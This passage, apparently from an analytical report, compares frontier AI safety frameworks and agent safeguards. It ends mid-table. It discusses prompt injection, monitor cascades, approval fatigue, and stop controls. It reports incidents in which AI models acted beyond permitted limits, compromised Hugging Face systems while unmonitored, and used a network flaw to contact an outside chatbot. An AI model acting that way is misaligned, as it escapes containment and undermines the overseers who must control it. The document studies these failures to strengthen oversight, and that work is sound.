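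Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders less basis for scrutiny. It covers governance in a single paragraph and does not require outside review of a safety case. The company has the most discretion where it can substitute its own view for a stated requirement, as it can with security levels. Version 3.1 is firmer than version 3.0 in one respect, though, because it drops "for example" from the phrase "if, for example", which introduced the conditions for accepting risk.

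Both companies give reasons for keeping discretion. Google DeepMind argues that risk assessment is still a young science, that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need, and that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer adopts them. Anthropic found lists of specific controls too rigid for future capabilities. It also argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

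These are good reasons not to fix every safeguard years in advance. They don't explain why Google DeepMind doesn't name who decides, since it could name a committee and still choose its safeguards freely. They also don't require a company to keep its arguments private. Anthropic has the better case on this point, because it gives up some firm rules but publishes more of its reasoning.

### One research agent at three companies

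Suppose each company builds an agent that can run AI research projects unaided for a week. It designs experiments, writes code and analyzes results, but people still choose the research questions and the agent cannot replace a whole team. The table shows what each framework would probably require, and its fourth row shows what would change if the agent could replace the research staff.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
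|---|---|---|---|
| Likely classification | High in AI self-improvement | Possibly below both AI research levels; at the tracked level if its stealth is sufficient | Below the automated research threshold; possibly at the misalignment threshold, depending on its access, stealth and how far staff rely on it |
| Before internal use | Capability assessment and High-standard security; possibly a report on misalignment safeguards if OpenAI finds long-range autonomy | No specific approval below every level; at the tracked level, approval of the remaining risk | Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of relevant decisions; no public analysis in advance, but one within 30 days of finding that the agent poses significantly greater risks than models already analyzed; the next Risk Report must cover large-scale autonomous research |
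| Before outside release | The same security; for a major release, published test results and reasons | Full capability assessment if the model is new; approval of the remaining risk at the tracked level | A published analysis with the release if the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed |
| If it could replace the research staff | Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified stronger protections, which it must also put in place | Safety case before high-risk internal use or release; Level 4 security or a judgment that other security is adequate | The five-part plan and a Risk Report; a duty to delay only in the two competitive situations |
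| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The week-long agent's classification at Google DeepMind could change depending on how the company reads "any team", which it could clarify in one sentence. If automating one small team's work is enough, the agent might reach the automation level and need a safety case before it does AI research. If the phrase means every team, the agent is far below that level.

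OpenAI has the lowest threshold for AI research, but the safeguards it requires mostly protect the weights from theft, which would not stop an agent already working inside the company from sabotaging code. Google DeepMind's review before high-risk internal use would address that danger better, but only if the agent reaches one of the company's capability levels. Anthropic's misalignment threshold describes the danger most accurately, but the company has 30 days to publish its analysis after finding that an agent poses significantly greater risks than the models already analyzed, and the agent could already be in use by then.

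## Choosing safeguards for the new tools or autonomy

If OpenAI rates the coding agent High in cybersecurity, its engineers still have to choose specific measures to meet the requirements that follow. For example, they must decide whether the agent can keep its browser logins and how long it can run unsupervised. The best place to start is with what the agent can newly reach or do, and how that could lead to harm.

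### Matching the measures to the change

A new tool usually creates risks of both misuse and misaligned action. Once the coding agent can log in to websites, a customer could use it to take over other people's accounts, or the agent could use a saved login for something outside its task. Refusals and account checks help prevent misuse but do little about misaligned action, where the customer is honest and the request is harmless. Credentials that work only for the assigned task help with both risks.

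Agents also make mistakes, and attackers can hijack them through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. OpenAI groups hijacking with misalignment because in both cases the system does harm its user did not ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds overeagerness, where an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. At Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

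The table covers the changes to the coding agent and two further powers that a company might give it.

| New tool or freedom | Possible misuse | Possible misaligned action or mistake | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal with network access | Attacks on other people's systems | Sending private code to an outside site | Sandbox, list of permitted addresses, refusals, classifiers that check commands |
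| Browser with logins | Fraud or account theft | Leaking data after reading hidden instructions | Narrow, short-lived credentials; blocked sites; confirmation before sending messages or changing permissions |
| Power to spend | Buying restricted goods | Wrong or repeated purchases | Fixed spending cap, approved sellers, confirmation before payment |
| Write access to live systems | Deliberate damage | Deleting data that the agent did not create | Read-only access by default, backups, confirmation before irreversible changes |
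| Longer unattended runs | Attacks that need no supervision | An early error that later steps build on | Time limits, review of the whole run, automatic pause after repeated blocks |
| Parallel copies | Attacks on a larger scale | One copy passing a bad instruction to the rest | Limit on copies per account, combined log, one control that stops them all |
| Customer fine-tuning | Training away the refusals | Unplanned changes in behavior | Checks on training data, new refusal tests, classifiers outside the model, account checks |

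Some of these measures work even if no one recognizes that an action is harmful. A spending cap, for example, limits a thief, a hijacked agent and a careless agent alike. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that sets where the company's coding agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy that sets when the agent must ask. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter, optional setting that restricts or turns off connections to the web and outside services. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes the company as saying that this setting is meant to block the last stage of a data theft and does not keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. A hijacked session could therefore still give the user a wrong answer, but it would have fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

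Fixed limits are less useful when each step is allowed and only the combination is harmful. An agent that can read a customer list and send email has the permissions it needs to leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. In these cases, a reviewer needs the original request and the agent's full trajectory (the sequence of steps it took). If several agents share the work, the reviewer needs their combined record.

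Being able to pause an agent and undo its actions limits the damage when harmful actions get past the other safeguards. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier checks actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes control. Pausing the twenty copies would require stopping every one and canceling its credentials and scheduled jobs.

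OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on avoiding destructive actions, but on difficult long runs it reversed its own changes perfectly only 52 percent of the time, up from 18 percent for GPT-5.4. A company should therefore keep backups that the agent can't alter. Payments and emails are harder to take back, so they are the best places to require confirmation.

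### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had to make many of these choices for ChatGPT agent, which it launched on July 17, 2025. The product combined a browser that could click and type, a research tool, a terminal and connections to apps such as Google Drive. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

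The protections for the browser and terminal came from separate product safety work, so the framework's requirements did not include most of the measures for the new tools.

OpenAI largely limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. It turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not use injected instructions to steal data from it, and it blocked some websites. It also trained the agent to ask the user before taking actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked 91 percent of the time overall, and at least 99.9 percent of the time before payments, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

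The limits mattered because the model resisted prompt injection only some of the time on its own. Without the other protections, it resisted 78 percent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67 percent of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, the o3 version of Operator, had fewer tools and scored somewhat higher, at 80 and 75 percent. It also refused 98 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 89 percent for ChatGPT agent.

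For biology, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors that checked user messages, tool calls and answers. The first, a fast classifier, flagged biology content, and the second, a slower reasoning model, judged whether that content was dangerous. Without the monitors, the model responded safely to 87.9 percent of prompts from expert testers. The fast classifier caught 96 percent of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set.

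If all three rates applied to the same prompts and the failures were independent, the monitors together would miss about 20 percent of dangerous answers, and about 2.4 percent of the expert prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. This estimate is too high for ordinary use because the test set was difficult, and too low for an attacker with a jailbreak that works on every layer, because the failures would no longer be independent. OpenAI also banned accounts that sought help with biological threats, so someone who needs many dangerous answers has to risk detection repeatedly.

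### What later agents changed

OpenAI has since retired the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes how ChatGPT Work can continue for hours and carry out scheduled tasks while the user is away. A safeguard that pauses the agent whenever the user leaves would therefore not suit it. Users choose when it needs their approval. Administrators can restrict its network access and tools, cap what their staff spend on it, and see the agent's actions as well as its conversations. ChatGPT agent's compliance logs omitted individual actions, which made it hard for customers to review a whole trajectory.

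With GPT-5.5, OpenAI also began putting the rules for when an agent should ask for confirmation in the system message, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each session. OpenAI can now correct a rule without retraining the model, and developers can adapt the rules to their products. The drawback is that developers who find the requests annoying can ask for fewer of them, although OpenAI keeps its own policy for high-risk actions. In tests, GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and 98 percent of high-stakes messages.

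Resistance to prompt injection can fall from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8 percent of known attacks through connected apps, while GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3 percent. Even a company that changes only the weights should therefore retest its tool safeguards.

The largest change is that software now makes many approval decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox. It handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as visits to new websites or edits outside the permitted folders. OpenAI stresses that the reviewing agent gives the working agent no additional permissions. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around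 99 percent of the actions it reviews.

### When users approve everything

Companies have good reason to rely less on users' approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Because most commands are safe, that rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

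The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The study may exaggerate the problem, because the testers had no project to protect and Anthropic was evaluating a feature that it wanted to make standard. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that more careful users would probably not close it. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

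OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent measure how often the agent asked for confirmation, but a prompt protects users only if they read it. If users had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, asking before every payment would have stopped about one wrong payment in seven. People may check a payment more carefully than a line of code, but OpenAI's figures don't measure this.

Adding more approval prompts can let more dangerous actions through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who sees hundreds and is approving out of habit by the time a malicious one arrives. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a user who must approve every action gets tired and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones, while a user who is asked only a few times stays alert and catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions they are asked about.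 Asking less often then stops more dangerous actions as long as the prompts cover at least 30 percent of them, because 30 percent of 17 percent is just over 5 percent.

Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, for instance because it named a script without showing its contents. A few reports involved both problems.

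A better prompt would state the action's consequence and appear only when that consequence matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing users whether they could recover from an action and saving stronger warnings for actions they couldn't recover from. Asking users to approve a plan before work begins may also help, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this among alternatives to approving each action. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

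### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Automated monitors don't get tired, but when harmful sessions are rare, most of their alarms can be false. Suppose an agent product handles a million sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it finds 9 or 10 of the harmful sessions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 530 is real.

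If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, the company would need just over 100 full-time reviewers, who would soon expect every alarm to be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would remove 4,500 alarms a day. Raising the catch rate wouldn't help the reviewers, since even a perfect rate would catch only half a harmful session more per day on average.

A second review stage can achieve most of that reduction. Anthropic runs a fast filter first, then has a slower model reason about whatever the filter flagged. In its tests, the second stage lowered the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. This removed about 95 percent of the false alarms and kept about 89 percent of the real detections. The figure for missed actions is rough because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous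 actions.

With the same proportions, the 5,000 false alarms would fall to about 235, and the average number of harmful sessions caught would fall from 9.5 to 8.4. About one alarm in 29 would then be real, and five reviewers could handle them all, but the company would miss roughly one more harmful session a day. The reduction in false alarms is worth that if the harm is a deleted folder, but perhaps not if it is an attack on a hospital. To guard against harms like the hospital attack, the company could send the most serious categories straight to a person.

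The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so Anthropic can let its classifier block actions without asking anyone. Banning accounts after a single alarm from the first detector would punish more than 500 innocent users for each guilty one.

Looking at accounts over time gives better evidence. Suppose a million users each run one session a day. The first detector would raise about 35,000 false alarms in a week, but if false alarms were independent, only about 520 harmless accounts would have two or more. In practice they cluster, because some users, such as security researchers, do ordinary work that looks suspicious every day. This is one reason to vet such users and give them trusted access.

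Published test results can also mislead readers who ignore base rates. OpenAI reported that 65 percent of the content its biology monitor flagged was dangerous, but the test set was full of difficult cases. Dangerous content is far rarer in ordinary traffic, and most harmless content there is easier to recognize, so the percentage could be very different in actual use.

### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

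Appendix C of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists arguments that OpenAI might make for its safeguards, with measures that would support each argument and ways to test those measures. The table gives a selection.

| Argument | Possible safeguards | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get the dangerous help | Refusal training, removal of dangerous knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks | How often expert attackers succeed for a given effort; jailbreaks found in past products |
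| Monitoring stops users in time | Classifiers, human investigators, bans | Share of harmful use caught, share of alarms that are correct, response times |
| People with access will not misuse it | Identity checks, vetting, gradual widening of access | Close monitoring for abuse as access widens |
| The model can't act alone | None, since this is a finding about capability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
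| The model has sound values | Training that carries over to new situations, control of deceptive behavior | Situations designed to provoke harmful actions; records of past use |
| The model follows instructions | Training on detailed rules of behavior | Realistic tests or large-scale use |
| Overseers catch harmful actions | AI monitor, required human approval, logs that nobody can edit | Testers who train or imitate a hostile agent; studies of how users respond to warnings |
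| The system lacks the means to do harm | Limits on internet access, credentials, files and memory | Attacks on the controls; trials of whether the model can defeat easier versions of them |

The tests in the last two rows are the most useful for an agent with new tools, because testers can run them before release and without trusting the model. If a monitor catches a tester imitating a hostile agent, it should have a good chance of catching a model that misbehaves in similar ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's ideas for safeguards against misalignment inadequate. That criticism applies best to the arguments about values and instructions, which rely heavily on nobody having seen the model misbehave.

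Unless the system blocks flagged actions outright, OpenAI also suggests in Appendix C studies showing that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Many confirmation prompts would fail this condition, and Anthropic's testers did not come close to meeting it with ordinary permission prompts. A company that wants to count user approval as a safeguard should therefore measure how often users reject dangerous actions late in a long session.

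For ChatGPT agent, for example, OpenAI reasoned that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need the model's help over weeks or months, so the main danger was a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards. AISI found seven, and OpenAI fixed them all. To test account enforcement, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through the process. Every active tester was sent to human review, and the process ended in bans. OpenAI accepted that people might find more jailbreaks after launch, but judged that these would be hard to discover and that bans, a reward program and quick repairs would limit the damage.

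It also gave people without biology training two quizzes on creating biological threats. With the agent, they averaged 50.5 percent on one quiz and 36.9 percent on the other, compared with 44.7 and 37.8 percent without it. The results are good evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large one.

The argument assumes a slow attack, which is reasonable for biology. It would not work for the coding agent, which might break into a network within an hour, long before a human reviewer could ban the account. For that agent, the Safeguards Report would have to rely mainly on measures that act immediately, such as real-time blocking, narrow credentials and limits on which networks the agent can reach.

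## Starting with limited internal use

Once the coding agent has its safeguards, the company's own engineers are usually the first to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Internal deployment is a sensible first stage because the company knows every user, can read the full record of each run and can withdraw the agent without letting customers down. Engineers also give the agent real work, which is messier than a test and so more likely to expose failures that the testers didn't foresee.

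Companies also have a commercial motive to use their strongest systems internally. Stix and colleagues argue that AI research is the scarcest and most valuable labor at an AI company, so the company gains most by using its strongest system for that research. If this works, the company can build the next system sooner and extend its lead. It may then prefer to keep the system to itself, and some systems might never be used outside the company that built them.

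### Why internal use carries its own risk

Researchers work with models that have not finished their safety training, and employees may use a version with weaker safeguards or wider permissions than the public one. At OpenAI, a model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety practices. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake damages one project, but the same mistake inside OpenAI could damage the systems that train, test or monitor other models.

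Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a system that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the company used it to automate AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers, the system could gain access and resources through that work. The second is that a few people with exclusive use of a very capable system could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. Both scenarios were speculative in 2025, but internal use can cause harm without either of them if a model pursues an ordinary task too persistently.

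Internal use also lacks an obvious moment for review. A public launch has a date by which the company knows it must finish its tests and documents, but internal use can begin when someone adds a few names to an access list, and it can spread team by team. The frameworks impose some duties on internal use, but most begin only at particular levels of capability or risk. Stix and colleagues recommend making the start of internal use a formal step. They want the company to test for covert misbehavior beforehand, grant access based on what each person needs, and give selected staff and government agencies a document describing the system. They also want one team to monitor internal use and a separate board to oversee the decisions.

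### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI learned a lot from limited early use of a general-purpose model that it designed to work alone for very long periods. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when employees began to use the model.

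OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use of the model, and during that time the model acted outside its permitted limits. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access to the model. Its tests before deployment had not captured the behavior, and the company warns that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such failures.

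OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that as the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and it trained the new model to keep following them. For an agent that runs for 24 hours, forgetting an instruction matters as much as defying it, because the agent may follow a rule all morning and break it in the evening.

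OpenAI next added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. Many of the existing controls judged one action at a time. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Leaving that decision to the user is a weak point, because Anthropic's testers rarely rejected dangerous commands, although users will probably consider an occasional pause more carefully than frequent permission prompts. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

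Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. By July 20, after several weeks of limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made their first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

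The replay was a good idea, but it provides limited evidence. OpenAI notes that a model will not always repeat its misbehavior, partly because of randomness and partly because the company cannot reconstruct the original setting perfectly. A rerun in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor catches misbehavior. If the model repeats a bad action in 30 percent of reruns, a single rerun has a 70 percent chance of producing nothing for the monitor to catch. Ten reruns produce three bad actions on average, with only a 3 percent chance of producing none. A company should therefore replay each incident until the model has misbehaved several times. Even then, replaying old incidents cannot show whether the monitor would catch a new kind of failure, which is a good reason to keep the restored access limited.

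### How much a small group of users can reveal

The size of the first stage determines which failures the company is likely to find. If 50 engineers each use the coding agent four times a day for 14 days, they run 2,800 sessions. If none fails, and the sessions are independent and typical of later use, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 930. That would be reassuring for a tool with 50 users, but the same rate would mean more than 1,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million sessions daily.

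Long runs make the problem worse, because the engineers complete fewer of them. If each engineer instead starts one day-long run every day, the group completes 700 runs in the two weeks, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 230. The company could extend the first stage or add more engineers, but rare failures will still appear for the first time after release.

Employees are also poor stand-ins for some customers. They are mostly honest, they know how the agent works, and few will try persistently to make it do something harmful, such as attack a hospital. Internal use can therefore provide good evidence about mistakes and misaligned action, but little about misuse.

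### Runs that OpenAI did not monitor

In early July 2026, models being tested in OpenAI's research systems compromised systems at Hugging Face. The incident showed the limits of monitoring only the uses that seem most dangerous. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, because these can combine advanced capabilities with tools and sensitive access. This left out some tests and training runs with tools, and Constantin reported that the model that escaped was not monitored.

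The main model in the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A review that begins only when a company prepares a launch would never have covered it. On July 4, an internal OpenAI service that the agents had been misusing became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

OpenAI's decision to monitor the riskiest work first was reasonable in principle, but it relied on knowing which work was riskiest, and the company had underestimated this model. Gaps in coverage can leave many incidents undetected, even with an accurate monitor. Suppose a monitor covers 60 percent of runs and detects 95 percent of the incidents in them. If incidents are equally likely in every run, it detects 57 percent of them overall. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would raise this to only 60 percent, while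 extending the original monitor to every run would raise it to 95 percent.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller training jobs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

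The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also separately found that Astra, which played no part in the incident, might have Critical cyber capability. The pause therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done after a containment failure alone.

The August rule on monitoring tool-using training and tests applies to models at least as capable as Sol. This closes the gap that mattered in July, because the main model in that incident was about Sol's size. But the rule still requires someone to judge how capable a new model is, which OpenAI had done badly. The company later relied less on that judgment. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, as well as most other uses inside and outside the company.

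### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI monitors the model in stages. Detectors inspect its internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

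If the alert takes the full half hour and the teams then use their own half hour, an agent that acts every five seconds completes 720 actions before anyone stops it, and twenty copies complete 14,400. A one-hour delay may be short enough to catch an error that grows slowly over a day-long run, but it is far too long to prevent a deleted database or a leaked password, which can take one action.

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training task that involved searching used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. At one action every five seconds, an agent could complete 1,800 actions in that time.

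Detection was quick. Most of the delay came after a person had started to look, so better detectors would have saved a few minutes at most. OpenAI needed a faster way to decide and to stop. Reaching the internet from an isolated run looks like a critical boundary violation, and if OpenAI classed it as one, the response took far longer than its August rule allowed. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and it added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

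OpenAI has since described a central system called Control Room that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, or about seven actions at the same pace. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write one into an experiment's code. For frontier research, the output also stops if Control Room itself fails. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the run stops automatically while the system pages the security team. This removes the human decision that took longest in September, but it also causes some unnecessary stops.

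### OpenAI's three stages

In its November account, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
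| External deployment | Wide use by people and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI keeps the tightest controls on research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than a public product, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training runs also produce huge numbers of actions that no person reads. OpenAI disconnects frontier training from the internet and has teams of its own strongest models try to break the isolation.

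When a model moves from research to internal deployment, it leaves isolation and gains access to the company's live systems, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Earlier practice made this step the easiest to overlook. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people and software can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay past coding work. OpenAI also applies the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use its coding agent must normally run the reviewing agent that checks risky actions.

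This sequence addresses much of what Stix and colleagues found missing in 2025. It gives internal use a starting point and a review, and matches protections to what the model can reach. OpenAI still makes the decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outside scrutiny comes mainly with public release, when OpenAI publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, arranges outside tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, describes a partial remedy, in which four outside organizations have begun to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

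### Anthropic's delays

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the first and largest part of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began.

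Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely. The delay appears to go further than Anthropic's written policy, which commits the company to delay only in two situations involving a model that could largely automate research.

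Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. This restricts the use that worries Stix and colleagues most and leaves time to study the model first. By the earlier arithmetic, two weeks of limited use could reveal a failure that occurs in one session in 100 but would probably miss one that occurs in one in 10,000.

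*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modeled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

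The waiting period could have a larger effect because it would apply again with each new model. If Anthropic kept to 14 days for as long as AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, the group expects that full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes legislation requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. For that estimate, the group assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every incremental improvement. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

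Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose six weeks to a competitor without postponing dangerous AI by six weeks. The estimate also excludes whatever Anthropic achieves in that time. If its work prevents someone from stealing the weights, that could be worth far more than a three-day delay.

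### What the controls cost research

Limiting internal use costs money and slows research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and many Astra workloads were still paused in August because engineers had not yet moved them to stronger environments. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covered, though the figure varied considerably between workloads. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for this.

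The 20 percent increase applies only to monitored inference. If monitored work made up half of a company's inference, its total inference computing would rise by 10 percent. In the worst case, a company with a fixed supply of computing power uses all of it for monitored inference and gets 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, as much work done. OpenAI's loss should be smaller, because training also uses computing power for things other than monitored inference.

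Pauses also delay work. The two-week halt before August 18 and another from September 20 to October 1 together lasted about 25 days. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented some of that delay, although Astra's capabilities also contributed to the first halt. Skipping these controls doesn't necessarily save a company time or money, because it may have to stop work after an incident, when it has less choice about what to stop.

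A general freeze also sets back safety, because it stops the work of alignment researchers, who need access to the strongest models. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research that improves capabilities. Both choices make the delay more useful, because the people looking for problems can continue while others wait.

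The hardest objection is that a company that waits alone takes on all the disadvantages of delay while its rivals continue. This is a strong reason to doubt that one company's pause would slow the field. It does little to weaken the case for controlling internal access, because a company's own agent can still harm it however fast its rivals move.

How much the company loses by limiting use also depends on what it holds back. Fifty engineers could start using the coding agent almost at once on copies of repositories, with no live credentials, full monitoring and a tested stop control. The company could give some of them write access after a set number of day-long runs without incident, and require a separate review before the agent touches the code that trains or monitors other models. Most of the engineers would lose little by waiting for that last permission, which is the one that could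 let the agent do the most damage.

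## Releasing to outside users in stages

After the company's engineers have used the coding agent for a while without serious trouble, the company can offer it to outsiders. It might start with a few invited testers, then add vetted organizations, paying users and finally everyone. It may also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build the model into their own software. The company knows less about its users at each step, and developers who use the API can connect the model to systems that the company can't see.

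Some companies also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model privately, train away its refusals and keep a copy. Publishing weights is permanent, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. In 2026, for example, Anthropic made its Mythos 5 model unavailable because of US export controls, then restored access for some US organizations once the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

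### Ways to limit a stage

A company can limit a stage by user, capability, tool permission or volume. The table shows how each limit might apply to the coding agent.

| What the company limits | Example | Risk it reduces most | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
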